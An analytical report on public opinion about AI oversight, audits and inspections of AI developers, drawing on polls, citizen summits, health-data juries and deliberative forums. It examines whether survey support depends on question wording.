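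Both sample statements for the winning topic are about being watched by AI. One calls AI-powered surveillance "a huge threat to personal privacy and basic rights", and the other asks for consent and for protection of people's likeness. Neither is about inspectors, cloud customers or trade secrets. One statement with support in both of the opinion groups the software found gives protecting privacy as a reason to regulate AI.

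The smaller of the two opinion groups (273 members, compared with 773 in the larger) was "a bit more concerned" about government overreach. Its members were more often Republican and more optimistic about AI. The larger group was keen on regulation of all kinds. The slides give no percentages for overreach, so they don't show how many people in either group wanted limits on inspectors.

### The Maryland question on training data

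In its 2025 survey, the Program for Public Consultation asked about a proposal that affects both trade secrets and freedom from search. Companies would have to tell the government, on request, how they trained their AI programs, summarize the training data and describe how they obtained it. They would not hand over sensitive information about individuals, such as medical or financial records. Officials would use the answers to trace the causes of faults found in tests or audits and to check whether the company had broken data privacy laws.

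Respondents rated two arguments for the proposal and two against. The table shows the percentage who found each one convincing. The total for the argument about leaks is one percentage point lower than the sum of its parts because of rounding.

| Argument | Very | Somewhat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: tests examine only some of a program's outputs, so officials also need to look inside | 30 | 48 | 78 |
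| Against: the state should not force companies to hand over information that could leak and compromise intellectual property | 21 | 39 | 59 |
| For: without disclosure, officials would learn of illegal data collection only if a whistleblower came forward | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Against: searching a company's property at will is contrary to constitutional principles, and an agency with suspicions can go to a judge | 24 | 42 | 66 |

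After this, 74 per cent favoured the proposal, including 77 per cent of Republicans, 76 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of independents. Support for audits was slightly higher, at 78 per cent.

In the sample, 66 per cent found the search argument convincing and 26 per cent opposed disclosure. By the same arithmetic as for pre-tests, at least 40 per cent must have found the argument convincing and still favoured disclosure, and the true figure could be as high as 66 per cent. The minimum is about 44 per cent among Republicans, 41 per cent among Democrats and 25 per cent among independents.

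This is evidence against the idea that most people treat freedom from search as an absolute bar to disclosure. It is weaker evidence about people with strong objections. The 24 per cent who found the search argument *very* convincing are fewer than the 26 per cent who opposed the proposal, so all of them may have opposed it. The 40 per cent could consist entirely of people who found the argument only somewhat convincing. Checking this would require comparing individual respondents' answers, because the published percentages are not enough.

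The final question also left out the judicial approval proposed in the search argument. Respondents had just read that an agency could make its case to a judge, who would decide whether the company had to disclose its data. They then had to favour or oppose disclosure whenever the government requested it. Someone who wanted disclosure with a judge's approval could not say so. They might have answered yes because some disclosure was better than none, or no because the safeguard was missing.

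Personal data raises a similar problem. The full description said that sensitive information about individuals was excluded, but the summary just before the verdict did not repeat this. Some supporters may have relied on the exclusion, while others may have forgotten it. Since everyone saw the same text, the result can't show how much support would fall if officials could see medical or financial records.

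Responses to the argument about leaks don't measure concern for trade secrets alone either. The argument combined an objection to government power, a warning about official data breaches and a point about intellectual property, and a respondent could have found it convincing for any of these reasons.

The argument about official searches convinced 67 per cent of Republicans, 65 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of independents. Independents found it more convincing than any of the other six objections to pre-tests or disclosure. They were also the least enthusiastic supporters. Although 61 per cent of them favoured disclosure, only 46 per cent scored it above 5 out of 10, so at least 15 per cent of independents favoured disclosure but rated it no better than "just tolerable".

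The most popular argument for disclosure was also about privacy. It was that companies might be using health records or pictures of children without consent, and it included the example of a company that had settled a lawsuit over face scans. At least 46 per cent of respondents must have found both this argument and the search argument convincing (80 + 66 − 100). These people were weighing intrusion by companies against intrusion by officials, more than privacy against safety.

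Disclosure of this kind is also fairly mild. A company would send in a written summary, and no official would enter the building, read the code or see what users had typed. Support for inspectors who do all three may be lower than the 74 per cent in favour of disclosure.

### Surveillance technology and the European citizen summits

SurPRISE, a European research project, let about 2,000 people in nine countries discuss surveillance for a whole day and write down their terms for it. According to the project's *Final publishable summary report*, governments often assume that citizens give up some privacy in exchange for security, and SurPRISE set out to test that assumption. The European Union funded the project for three years from February 2012.

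Most of them attended one of 12 large "citizen summits". They received a booklet of about 40 pages in advance, then watched seven-minute films in which experts disagreed, talked in small groups with a facilitator and answered about 100 questions on keypads. Participants in each country considered two of three technologies: "smart" security cameras, smartphone location tracking, and deep packet inspection, which can read the content of messages sent over the internet. Each group then wrote a recommendation to policymakers.

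Across all the summits, 72 per cent of participants agreed that surveillance-based security technologies were eroding privacy in general. The figure ranged from 38 per cent in Hungary to 91 per cent in Spain.

The clearest figures on change come from two summits in Birmingham with 214 participants. Dibb, Ball and Degli Esposti (2025), in *Developing the Citizen Summit Method*, report that concern about privacy in society rose from 46 per cent at the start to 65 per cent at the end, and concern about participants' own privacy from 35 to 69 per cent. Thirty per cent said their attitude to the technologies had become more negative, and 15 per cent more positive. Participants had received the booklet before they gave their first answers, so these figures exclude any effect it had. The article reports no control group, but outside events are unlikely to explain a 34-point rise within one day.

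At the end, 90 per cent of the Birmingham participants believed that these surveillance technologies helped to improve national security. 68 per cent thought the intrusiveness of smart cameras was justified, but only 46 per cent thought the same of deep packet inspection. One participant wrote that deep packet inspection should be used only on people who had been charged with a crime.

SurPRISE concludes that the idea of a trade-off is far too simple. Participants were more willing to accept a technology they thought effective and less willing to accept one they thought intrusive. But, except for deep packet inspection, acceptance was no higher when people considered a technology both intrusive and effective. They tended to think more intrusive technologies were less effective. People who felt more threatened were not generally more accepting, although those who worried about their safety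 online were.

These results count against the claim that citizens will accept any intrusion if it is useful enough. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that people weigh benefits and drawbacks, because someone who did that would also prefer effective technologies and dislike intrusive ones. Dibb and colleagues go further and argue that support depends on whether people trust the institutions involved, not on the privacy or security aspects of the technology. That is hard to reconcile with SurPRISE's own analysis, in which trust, effectiveness and intrusiveness were all significant influences.

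Trust mattered, and it was low. Only about three in ten Birmingham participants thought the security agencies that used the technologies were trustworthy. Sixteen per cent agreed that agencies using smart cameras did not abuse their power, and 12 per cent agreed for agencies using deep packet inspection.

Most of the participants' conditions were about controlling those who do the monitoring. Birmingham groups asked for legislation that ordinary people could understand, published statistics on how often agencies intercepted messages, and an independent body to supervise the agencies. One group wanted the public to elect that body. Most participants opposed letting private companies run the systems or handle the data.

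Participants across the nine countries found surveillance more acceptable if it had specific targets and if officials had reasonable evidence before they began. They also preferred systems that let people see and correct the data held about them. Some wanted alternatives to surveillance, as the project's coordinator stressed in the Institute of Technology Assessment's *Surveillance and Privacy* (2014). The project's final recommendations include review by independent judicial authorities, but researchers and outside experts helped to draft them, so they don't reflect citizens' views alone.

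The project's legal researchers also developed a theory that fits the view of privacy as a condition. They suggest that every fundamental right has a core that the state may never violate and a periphery that it may restrict for good reasons and in proportion to the benefit. The core of privacy might include sensitive data and confidential relationships. Under such a rule, an inspector might be allowed to record the serial numbers of chips but not to read a user's conversation about an illness, however useful. Participants did not vote on this theory.

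### Health records and the English citizens' juries

Citizens' juries on health records in England moved in the opposite direction. The Health e-Research Centre (HeRC) at the University of Manchester held two in January 2016, each with 17 people who met for three days. According to HeRC's *Health Data on Trial* (2016), the jurors had to decide whether a National Health Service (NHS) body should be allowed to combine patients' records from family doctors and hospitals for research and similar purposes. The records would not include names or addresses, but there would still be a small risk that someone could identify a patient from the details.

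The organisers chose jurors from 355 eligible applicants so that each jury roughly matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and views on data sharing. Jurors heard five witnesses, including an official from the data protection regulator, a researcher who argued for wider use and a campaigner who argued for more control by patients. Three outside experts checked the material for bias. Both juries had the same programme and witnesses, so the organisers could see whether different people would reach a similar conclusion.

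Tully reports in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* that 33 of the 34 jurors supported using records for research by the end. Of these, 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out, 6 wanted to include only patients who opted in, and 3 thought publishing the plans was enough. In questionnaires that jurors filled in separately before and after, the number who preferred an opt-in system fell from 10 to 4.

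The questionnaires also show whom jurors would allow to use the records. The table combines both juries.

| Who wants the records, and why | Before (of 34) | After (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| NHS staff deciding which services to fund | 17 | 32 |
| NHS staff researching prescriptions | 29 | 32 |
| University staff researching prescriptions | 23 | 29 |
| Local authorities planning care homes | 10 | 16 |
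| A private company comparing deaths after surgery for a hospital | 6 | 16 |
| A drug company considering research on a genetic disease | 12 | 22 |
| An insurer setting premiums | 2 | 4 |

Support for access rose for every user but remained very low for the insurer. Some jurors moved in the other direction, which the totals don't show. In the second jury, the number who would give local authorities access was 6 both before and after, because three jurors changed their minds to yes and three to no. According to Tully's abstract, 17 jurors became more willing to share data and 2 moved towards more control by patients. On the narrower question of whether to create the records, 11 moved towards public benefit, according to the article.

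The two juries agreed more on principles than on details. All 17 members of the first jury supported the new records when they voted on that question alone, compared with 13 of 17 in the second. Both juries wanted to limit access to organisations that could show a clear public benefit, needed these particular records and could keep them secure.

A second pair of juries, held in November 2016, gives a better idea of which reasons jurors considered good. Connected Health Cities (2017), a health-data programme in the north of England, put several proposed uses of health records to 36 people in Manchester and York over four days. Support for giving records without names to a large software company to train its AI to help diagnose sepsis rose from 13 jurors to 30. Support for giving them to a fitness-app developer fell from 7 to 2.

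A chain of health clubs wanted to identify members at risk of a heart attack. It asked for overall totals rather than individual records, so its request posed less privacy risk than the software company's. Nine jurors supported the request at the start, but none did at the end. Jurors apparently cared more about who would benefit than about how much the data revealed. In both juries, the most common reason for rejecting a commercial use was that the company might be seeking profit without a clear public benefit.

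Information didn't always make jurors more willing to share data. Support for a university project to help doctors find frail elderly patients who needed extra care fell from 30 jurors to 22. Some of the main reasons for opposing the programme's own projects had little to do with privacy. Manchester jurors worried that nobody would pay to act on the findings and that some communities would be stigmatised. York jurors were more concerned about data breaches and about patients not knowing how researchers were using their records.

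Jurors' views of the existing safeguards also depended on who would receive the data. Thirty-four of the 36 thought the safeguards were certainly or probably sufficient for the programme's own projects, which NHS staff and universities would run. Only 14 thought the same for the proposed uses by companies.

Institutions with an interest in using health data paid for all four juries. John Ainsworth, who had argued for wider use of the data as a witness before the first pair of juries, directed the programme that commissioned the second pair. The organisers published their methods and had outsiders check for bias, and few jurors complained of bias. This reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that the organisers steered the result.

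Opinion probably shifted in different directions in Birmingham and in the health juries partly because the subjects differed. Jurors could see how research might help patients, whereas summit participants had to judge technology that might be used to watch them. The summits also took place soon after Edward Snowden's revelations about American spying had caused controversy over internet surveillance. The studies can't separate these causes, but they show that people don't always care less about privacy once they know more.

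### How far these findings apply to inspecting companies

Participants in the European studies judged what others could do with information about people like themselves, whereas in an AI inspection the state would mainly examine a company. The studies' findings are therefore more useful for some interests than for others. The studies are also about a decade old, and Europeans may have different expectations of the state than people elsewhere.

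They apply best to users' personal data. Giving an inspector access to a chatbot's usage logs is similar to giving a researcher access to patient records, and the health jurors' conditions could work for both: a clear public purpose, no more data than necessary, no names, and good security. An inspector checking whether a data centre is training a large new model will rarely need to know who uses existing ones. Citizens who resemble the health jurors would probably accept access on those terms.

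The jurors' favourite safeguard, the right to opt out, is harder to apply to AI inspections. When patients opt out of research, the results become somewhat less complete, but if developers or cloud customers could opt out of inspections, those with something to hide would do so first. Users could perhaps be allowed to keep their conversations from inspectors, but the same option would be open to someone using a model to plan a crime. A law that followed the jurors' wishes would therefore need another way to give people control, such as publishing who had looked at what and why.

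Summit participants preferred surveillance with specific targets and evidence of wrongdoing. That limit would cause real difficulties for routine audits and unannounced inspections, which are useful because they need no prior suspicion. An agency that had to produce evidence before it looked might never find a training run that a developer had failed to report. But people who object to blanket surveillance of citizens may accept routine checks on companies, just as they may accept hygiene inspections of restaurants. One possible compromise is to let inspectors count chips without a court order but require one for logs and customer records. This would meet many of the requests made at the summits and in the Maryland search argument, although neither the summit participants nor the Maryland group voted on it.

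A know-your-customer rule looks more like blanket surveillance because the cloud provider must check customers who are under no suspicion. But if the rule covers only customers who rent enough compute to train a very large model, it will affect few private individuals. The summit findings suggest that people would prefer such a narrow rule. The findings don't show whether people would object to a lower compute threshold that also covered university laboratories and small companies.

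The findings are least helpful on trade secrets, since neither the summit participants nor the health jurors had to consider protecting a company from the state. Both groups were suspicious of commercial motives, so they might have little sympathy for a developer that refused an audit to protect its profits. They might feel differently about secrets that could harm the public if they leaked, such as the weights of a dangerous model. The same suspicion could apply to private auditors. Most Birmingham participants did not want companies to run surveillance systems or hold the data, so they might not trust a firm that a developer picks and pays, as the Illinois bill allows, with users' conversations.

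## The view that the answers depend too much on wording

Sceptics think policymakers should not rely on either the large majorities for audits or the conditions people attach to them, because a pollster can get a different answer by changing a few words. They argue that few citizens have ever thought about auditing an AI developer, that many agree with any proposal that sounds protective, and that pollsters rarely mention drawbacks in their questions. If they are right, a figure such as "80 per cent support" for audits mostly reflects how the pollster worded the question.

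Three American organisations tested part of this view in 2026 by varying their questions, but only one test was about government oversight of AI companies.

### Answers from people without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in the 1960s, after studying Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, but roughly as many moved one way as the other, so the overall result hardly changed. People's 1956 answers also matched their 1960 answers about as well as they matched their 1958 answers. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the match should have weakened with time. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest answered more or less at random.

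Dreksler and colleagues reviewed about 1,800 questions that researchers asked about AI between 2014 and 2023, and found that only 11 per cent offered "I don't know" as an answer. Even when people can say they don't know, some claim knowledge they can't have. The review cites an example from the polling firm Ipsos, which adds a made-up politician to its surveys. In 2022, 12 per cent of respondents said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about this person.

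Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), in which 89 per cent supported independent review of powerful AI systems, is open to the same criticism. Verasight reports that the other 11 per cent were opposed, which leaves nobody undecided. But many respondents gave no opinion on other questions when they had that option. Thirty-five per cent were not sure whether the government or the companies should have the final say in a safety dispute, and 33 per cent said they lacked the information to judge the industry's own proposals. When asked whether they trusted the government or the developer Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Only about half had heard of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

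Since 89 per cent of the sample backed independent review and 56 per cent had no opinion on the Anthropic question, at least 45 per cent must have done both. This suggests that many supporters had only a general principle in mind. It doesn't prove that their support was meaningless, because a person can want outsiders to check powerful AI without following a particular dispute.

Respondents may also not care much about the views they report. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, the most alarming answer available, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 25 per cent of voters expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction therefore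 apparently had other priorities. Sceptics can fairly ask how much weight a government should give such answers.

### Agreeing with whatever sounds protective

*Agreement bias*, which psychologists call acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The psychologist Lee Cronbach described it in the 1940s in students taking true-false tests, who tended to mark "true" when they didn't know the answer. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed it in opinion polls in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They asked one random group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame. A majority of each group agreed.

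In three survey questions reported in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), respondents read a statement and could agree, disagree or say they were not sure. Eighty-six per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. In the third question, 84 per cent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. Someone who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to be careful had no good way to answer that question.

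None of the three statements included a drawback or an opposing view, and agreement with them was higher than support for any of the oversight proposals in the same survey. Agreement bias may explain some of the difference, but so may the content of the statements, since few people would object to an off switch in principle.

The bias towards agreeing can't be overwhelming, because people do reject statements about AI. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35 per cent agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37 per cent disagreed and 27 per cent did neither. Sceptics might answer that the public leans towards caution, so a favourable statement about AI doesn't test the bias. They could add that in a different Verasight survey, 52 per cent said AI's harms outweigh its benefits. But the surveys had different samples as well as different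 questions, so wording may explain only part of the gap.

### Eight questions about government oversight

The AI Policy Institute's survey is the most direct test of whether support for oversight holds when the wording changes. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Five questions offered a choice between two approaches, and three asked about a single proposal. The table gives the percentage who favoured oversight, the percentage who opposed it or chose the alternative, and any drawback or opposing argument that respondents read.

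| Question | Drawback or opposing argument | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | None | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71 | 13 | 16 |
| A focus on safety review, or on helping companies develop AI quickly | The need to stay ahead of foreign competitors | 69 | 19 | 12 |
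| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68 | 20 | 12 |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | None | 65 | 22 | 14 |
| A formal review process set up by executive order | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control | 65 | 19 | 15 |
| Safety standards led by government, or by companies | Companies understand the technology best | 62 | 24 | 14 |
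| Tests by government experts for national security risks | Government influence over companies, slower development | 59 | 23 | 18 |

Support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across the eight questions and always exceeded opposition by at least five to two. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported it on every question, with a low of 56 per cent. The AI Policy Institute concludes that support persists across framings.

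Mentioning drawbacks made less difference than sceptics might expect. The most popular option, mandatory guardrails, was presented without any drawbacks, and the least popular was presented with two. But required review was also presented without drawbacks and was no more popular than the executive order, which was presented with three. The bill requiring safety tests got 71 per cent support even though respondents had just read that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

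The questions do not isolate the effect of wording, however, because they describe different policies. The one about national security tests described work that the government was already doing with companies, without specifying whether it would be compulsory. The other described a bill that would oblige every company to test its most powerful systems, so some people may have had good reasons to support one and not the other. The institute could have tested the effect of wording better by describing a single policy to everyone and showing the objections to only a random half.

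The institute says it used such split samples for several topics. Its published results give the number of respondents for questions that only some people answered, such as how they voted in 2024, but give no separate numbers for the eight oversight questions. If all 1,007 people answered all eight, some may have repeated an earlier answer to seem consistent, which Dreksler and colleagues list as a common problem in surveys. The range of results would then be narrower than if each question had been put to a fresh sample.

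The institute is an advocacy group, so it also has an interest in the outcome. Its press release *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) claims that voters "want lawmakers to act". Its own staff wrote and reviewed the June questions, several of which mentioned bioweapons or cyberattacks. To check its methods, the institute paid the polling firm YouGov in 2023 to repeat some of its earlier questions, and the results were similar. But YouGov used identical wording, so this tested the institute's sample and could not reveal a slanted question.

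### When the alternative changes

Another result from the June survey looks more damaging. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent of respondents chose a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research had shown that it would be safe. Only 21 per cent chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory guardrails, although the institute described the ban in almost the same words. Support for keeping new data centres out of the respondent's community fell similarly, from 57 to 38 per cent, once people could choose data centres with AI guardrails instead.

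Many respondents may have had stable preferences even though support for a ban fell by 42 points between the two questions. Anyone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first question and guardrails in the second. The overall results fit this ranking, since guardrails beat no regulation by 78 to 8 and beat the ban by 66 to 21.

Policymakers can learn little from a figure for "support" unless they know what the alternative was. Navigator Research found a 40-point difference in net support between a message about building data centres with protections for consumers and one about slowing or stopping their construction. Similarly, support for compulsory audits may look very high when the alternative is no audits, and lower when the alternative is audits that companies accept voluntarily. The institute's question about required and voluntary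 review is therefore more useful than its question about guardrails, because companies have been offering voluntary checks.

### The cost of national control

Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, designed a survey to find out which goals people would give up once they learned the drawbacks. Forbes Tate Partners questioned 2,036 people online for it between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then rated principles presented with a drawback, and finally chose between principles that might conflict.

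Support for international cooperation on AI was 47 per cent when no drawback was mentioned, but 34 per cent when cooperation was described as requiring the United States to cede control. That 13-point drop is more than a quarter of the original support. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even if only half the sample had seen each version.

The question was about coordinating the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 83 per cent wanted to slow AGI down until the risks were better understood, when asked without any mention of a trade-off. Many of them evidently did not want an international arrangement to manage the slowdown, particularly one that limited American control.

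When respondents had to choose between international coordination and full US control, 49 per cent chose coordination and 41 per cent chose US control. This seems hard to reconcile with the 34 per cent, because coordination would presumably limit US control in either case. One possible explanation is that people who were lukewarm about coordination chose it over the alternative but would not say they supported it. Another is that "ceding control" sounds more like a defeat than "coordination" does. Sceptics could reasonably cite the difference as an example of answers depending on wording.

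Mentioning other drawbacks had almost no effect on the ratings. Trust and verification were still important to 86 per cent of respondents when the question added that verification might slow innovation, and accountability was still important to 87 per cent when the question added that it might expose companies to lawsuits. People seem to have paid attention to what the drawback was, and slower innovation worried them much less than losing national control. This is some evidence that they weren't agreeing at random.

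People can call a principle important without supporting a particular law. Child safety was the highest-rated principle, with 90 per cent calling it very important. But Fathom found that the public was split between verifying a product's safety for children before launch and releasing it sooner with continued monitoring, so there was no consensus on the kind of check an auditor might carry out.

Other polls on cooperation also got different results when they described the partners differently. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026), six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI instead of coordinating with other countries. When Gallup offered the alternatives of working with a small or a large group of *allies*, only 19 per cent of Republicans chose working independently. The samples and dates differed, so this is not a controlled test,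 but Republicans may well have felt differently about allies than about "other countries", which could include China.

### A politician's name

A *cue* is a piece of information, such as the name of a party or politician, that people use as a shortcut when they judge a policy they know little about. Verasight (2026) tested one in a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. It randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question about requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. In general, 69 per cent supported the transfer, but 64 per cent did when the question linked it to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed it.

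Random assignment makes this comparison more reliable than most of those above, but the effect is small. If about half the sample saw each version, the margin of error for the difference would be roughly 5 points, so the drop may be partly or entirely due to chance. The average could also hide larger changes within each party. For example, if Sanders's name raised support by 5 points among Democrats and cut it by 15 among an equal number of Republicans, the average for the two parties would fall by only 5.

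A stock transfer has little to do with audits, so the result shows only that a cue might affect support for AI policies. Sceptics may be more interested in the 69 per cent. Taking half of a company from its shareholders is far more drastic than inspecting it, yet support was about as high as for several oversight measures in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Many Americans may really want both. Or they may support almost any measure against AI companies, in which case a majority for audits is weak evidence of support for audits in particular.

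### Whether opinion changed in 2026

Differences in question wording make it hard to tell whether the security incidents of summer 2026 increased support for oversight. Verasight found 89 per cent support in June and Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in September, but they asked different questions, so the three-point gap doesn't show that support fell.

Few surveys regularly repeat the same questions, and in January 2025 Dreksler and colleagues knew of none on American attitudes to AI. Germany had one from 2020 to 2024, with about a thousand respondents each month, but it ended long before the incidents.

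The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has since repeated several questions word for word. It surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 took part both times. The centre uses a probability-based panel, meaning it recruits people at random instead of letting them sign up. One question was whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

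The share who said "too little" rose from 65 to 68 per cent, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7, so opinion may not have moved. The share who said "too much" stayed at 8 per cent. Among Republicans, "too little" rose from 53 to 58 per cent, but in a group of about 500, that change could easily be due to chance.

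Among the same respondents, opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months, far more than chance would explain. The survey could therefore detect a large shift in opinion, and it found none on regulation. However, fieldwork ended on 19 July, before most of the news about OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face. The results are a useful baseline for measuring the effect of those incidents, but they can't show what it was.

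The Annenberg figures also allow a rough version of Converse's test. The centre calculated how closely each person's answers in the two surveys matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country over the next ten years and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. Opinions about AI's impact were thus about as stable as people's reports of their own AI use, and much more stable than random answers would be. The 0.64 figure leaves out about one in eight of the people surveyed twice, probably because they were unsure at least once, and the centre gives no correlation for the question about regulation.

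### Direction and size

Defenders of the polls accept that wording can move a result by 10 or 20 points, but reply that a majority that holds across several wordings still shows which side most people are on. Guessing alone could not produce such a majority, because people who choose at random between two options should split about evenly. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65 per cent preferred required review and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. Even if all of the 22 per cent were guessing, and another 22 per cent guessed the other way, the remaining 43 per cent would still support required review and nobody with a real opinion would oppose it.

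Agreement bias can't explain that result either, since respondents chose between two described options rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. A more serious possibility is that all the questions were slanted the same way. If every version made AI sound dangerous, the same pollster would keep finding support for oversight however it reworded the questions.

Questions from organisations without the institute's agenda make it less likely that the answers depend too much on wording. Annenberg's question about regulation mentioned no dangers and offered "too much" as readily as "too little", yet about two-thirds of respondents chose "too little". People also raise regulation themselves. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, which is based on open-ended answers, lack of regulation was among the most common worries, along with job loss and misinformation.

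The reply is convincing for the general claim that most Americans want more oversight of AI companies and want it to be compulsory. But a legislator can't learn from these surveys whether support is nearer 60 or 80 per cent, and the difference could matter if opponents spend heavily on advertising. It is also unclear whether most Americans support international oversight at all. Fifty-five per cent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents supported shared safety standards with other countries after reading arguments on both sides, but only 34 per cent of Fathom's supported cooperation that meant ceding US control. A government that proposed to let foreign inspectors into American data centres could not rely on either figure to predict public support.

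## Whether opinions change when citizens deliberate

A proposal might have majority support under several question wordings but lose it after people spend a day debating it. Deliberative Polls and citizens' panels can test this because they give participants time to learn about a proposal and hear from people who disagree with them. If most participants still supported auditing AI developers afterward, legislators could rely on that result more than on the result of an ordinary poll.

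Opinions can be stable in several senses. The *group average* is stable if the same share of participants supports a proposal before and after the discussion. *Individual answers* are stable if the same people support it both times. A change in opinion is *lasting* if it persists after participants go home. Reports on deliberation mostly give group averages, which show little about whether individuals changed their answers and nothing about whether any change lasted.

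Suppose 100 people discuss whether inspectors should be allowed to enter a data centre unannounced, and 60 of them support the idea both before and after. Perhaps nobody changed their mind. But the total would also be 60 both times if the answers had moved like this:

| | Support after | Oppose after |
|---|---|---|
| Support before | 40 | 20 |
| Oppose before | 20 | 20 |

Here 40 people switched sides, half of them in each direction. Some may have been persuaded by a good argument, but guessing would produce a similar pattern. If everyone answered at random each time, with a 60 per cent chance of saying yes, about 36 of every 100 people would support the idea both times, 16 would oppose it both times and 48 would switch. An unchanged average of 60 per cent could therefore come from a firm majority or from people with no real opinion.

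To tell the difference, researchers have to link each person's two answers and do the same for a control group. Switching that is just as common in the control group probably has little to do with the discussion. If hardly anyone in the control group switches, the discussion probably did change minds, even though the average stayed the same.

### Stanford's poll on Colorado's AI law

The national Deliberative Poll of October 2025 is the recent deliberation closest to the subject of audits. Its participants considered proposals from Colorado's 2024 law on decision-making algorithms. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, they discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing; consumer rights; and the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system, whether or not they built it).

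Some of these responsibilities resemble oversight. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Engrossed* (2024), a version of the bill from before final passage, required developers to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days, and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid such discrimination. Deployers would be presumed to have taken reasonable care if they ran a risk management programme, completed an impact assessment and met certain other conditions.

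These duties mostly require companies to look for problems themselves and report them. People who support these duties don't necessarily want outsiders to check the companies' work, so even overwhelming support would be only indirect evidence of support for audits.

The lab's summary of the poll gives the topics and sample sizes, but the results are in a separate report. The sample sizes limit how small a change the poll could detect. The 7-point margin of error for the 202 national participants applies only to a single percentage. When researchers question the same people twice, the margin for the change is roughly 1.96 × √(*s*/*n*), where *s* is the share who switch in either direction and *n* is the number of people.

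If a fifth of the 202 national participants switched, the margin of error for the change would be about 6 points. Researchers then have to subtract the change among the 273 people in the control group, which is also subject to chance. The margin for the difference would be about 8 points if a fifth of each group switched, and between 11 and 12 if two-fifths did. A 7-point effect in the national sample might therefore be due to chance. In Colorado, with 52 participants and a control group of 67, the margin would be about 16 points even if only a fifth of each group switched, so only a very large effect could be distinguished from chance.

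Colorado has also rewritten the law since the poll. SB 26-189 removed the requirements that deployers carry out a detailed risk management policy and complete a lengthy impact assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Existing state discrimination laws now apply to the regulated systems, replacing the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The participants' 2025 conclusions about impact assessments therefore concern a stricter law than the one Colorado now has.

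### A forum on AI glasses

Another deliberation shows in more detail how opinions on AI change. In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta, which makes AI glasses, held a forum on wearable AI with 319 Americans (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The forum followed the usual format of a Deliberative Poll, except that participants met by video. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, encouraging quiet participants and stepping in when people were rude.

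Participants discussed who may collect personal data and who should make the rules, although their topic, AI glasses, is only distantly related to data-centre inspections. For some of the proposals, the table shows the percentage of participants in support, the percentage with no opinion, and the change in the average score on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | No opinion before | No opinion after | Change in average score |
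|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses decide for themselves what to record | 18.2 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 3.9 | −0.8 |
| Glasses record only when the user tells them to | 72.5 | 85.5 | 10.0 | 1.9 | +0.6 |
| No rules on using glasses in public | 35.8 | 24.3 | 8.3 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Governments decide how people use them in public | 31.6 | 38.9 | 10.6 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| Companies decide how people use them in public | 22.7 | 23.9 | 9.9 | 2.2 | +0.1 |
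| People decide for themselves in public | 59.2 | 67.9 | 10.7 | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| Workplaces and schools decide on their own premises | 62.7 | 80.4 | 6.7 | 1.7 | +1.3 |

Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves what to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent, while support fell by only 2.2 points. Most of the movement was among people who had started in the middle of the scale or with no opinion.

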